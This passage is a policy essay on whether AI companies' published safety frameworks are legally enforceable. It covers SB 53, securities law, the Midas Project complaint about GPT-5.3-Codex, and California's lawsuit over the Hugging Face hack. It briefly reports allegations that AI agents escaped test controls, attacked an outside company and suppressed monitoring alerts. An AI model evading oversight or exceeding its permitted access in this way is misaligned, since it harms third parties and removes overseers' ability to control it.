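A published promise can also create liability under older laws against deception. If a company tells customers that its staff watch every hacking test live, and nobody does, the statement may be unlawful whatever the company's framework says. Deception is much harder to prove if the company says only that it "aims" to supervise its tests.

Anthropic has had a further reason to be careful since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under American law, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over later statements usually have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

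Johnston, in a Harvard working paper on companies' environmental claims, explains why such liability matters. If every company has a reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, the market will not produce reliable information on its own. Paying an outside firm to certify the claims does not solve the problem, because investors then have to decide whether to believe the certifier. The threat of a lawsuit gives both the company and the certifier a reason to be accurate.

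But these lawsuits protect investors' money rather than public safety. If a company skips a safety test and launches early, and its share price rises, its shareholders have no loss to sue over. A company that openly weakens a commitment also isn't deceiving anyone.

Courts have also been reluctant to treat ethical statements as facts. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly because it considered a code of conduct aspirational. Courts would probably treat a promise to develop AI "responsibly" the same way. Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that it had delayed training by more than a month is different because it is either true or false.

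### Complaints, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

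OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes.

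A reader of the framework would have learned about the second condition only when OpenAI released a model that depended on it, though the company may be right about what it intended. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original text was unambiguous. If a company can settle a rule's meaning on launch day, it can easily avoid the law's duty to justify revisions by calling them clarifications.

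The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it had published no finding by the end of November. The complaint still shows how the law has changed what critics can do. In 2025, they could only call a company reckless when a safety report was missing. Under the law, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of an offence punishable by a fine, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of a particular sentence.

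The attack on Hugging Face in July led to much heavier pressure. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including its safety policies for tests and any staff warnings about them. They also demanded that it stop running tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it was running them safely.

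Meeting that demand by stopping difficult hacking tests could have left OpenAI less able to keep the promise in its framework, because the company needs those tests to find out whether a model has reached the Critical level. The attorneys general could reply that a test that attacks a real company is not a safety measure.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI announced its pause in some internal work on GPT-6 Astra. The threat of legal action is therefore another possible cause of that pause, although OpenAI may have made the decision before the letter arrived.

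In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack. He then subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the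 conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No ruling on the merits had been reported by the end of November, so the suit's claims remain allegations.

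The suit alleges both that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive and that its testing was dangerous. The deception claim would make published statements a source of liability, while dangerous testing could be unlawful even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models. If California wins only on the testing claim, the case will do little to establish whether companies must keep their promises.

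The claims described in these reports do not rely on SB 53. Older laws may have been more useful because SB 53's fines are small and the Hugging Face attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California may also have more direct power over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta approved the company's 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Because Bonta could enforce the agreement, OpenAI could not drop that commitment just by editing a web page.

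### The White House accord

While California was preparing its subpoena, the federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a self-described "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also covers outside auditors and board committees, but nobody can enforce it in court.

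*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adopts a definition of accountability that requires someone outside a company to be able to see what it does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. An auditor under the accord might be able to see what a company does. California's subpoena is a way to get both information and explanations, and the lawsuit seeks consequences from a court. Like the 2023 White House pledges, the accord has no equivalent.

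The accord could still have some indirect legal force. If a signatory falsely told customers or investors that it had the promised controls, laws against deception might apply. But a company could avoid that risk by saying little about how it carries out the accord.

State enforcement is not secure either. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A company deciding how much to spend on complying with SB 53 has to consider whether the law will survive.

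### Whether enforcement makes promises vaguer

An enforceable promise can be expensive to break, so a company has a reason to promise less. SB 53 punishes a developer for violating its framework but not for setting a high threshold. The imaginary company with a limit of 50 hacking tasks could replace that limit with a statement that it "will consider hacking tests when deciding on release". It could then release a model that completed 90 tasks and still follow its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

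Anthropic has put its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Zhu describes the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the language of SB 53 and is less well known than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against the texts. Keeping the documents separate might protect the more ambitious policy, because lawyers have less reason to weaken a document that the state does not enforce, but it also means the boldest promises may have the least legal backing.

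Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 made frameworks weaker overall. Zhu recorded many weakened commitments, but OpenAI and Meta both made substantial changes in early 2025, before California passed the law. Researchers could compare how often companies weakened commitments before and after January 2026, but competition also grew during that period and could explain some of the weakening.

The lawsuit against OpenAI could also discourage disclosure. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other laboratories may conclude that honest reports help the people who sue them. Mandatory reporting limits this problem, because a company that hides a serious incident also takes a legal risk. But companies can still choose not to publish research that the law does not require them to disclose.

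Customers and competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that nobody can enforce. A company considering whether to hold back a model would worry less about its competitors if they faced a large fine for releasing a similar one. SB 53 helps only a little, because each company sets its own threshold and one may set it much higher than another. A law with a common standard, such as the limit on the pace of AI progress that Amodei has proposed, would deal with that problem directly.

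Short and Toffel's findings suggest that regulators should also put more effort into inspection than threats. The EU seems better placed to do this than California, since the AI Office receives reports before a model's launch and can test the model itself. Its staff could ask a company to explain a changed threshold before the company relies on it, instead of reading a justification a month later.

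A legislature could write the 50-task limit into law, which would stop the company from weakening it. But legislators would then have to choose a test that would still measure the danger after several more years of AI progress.
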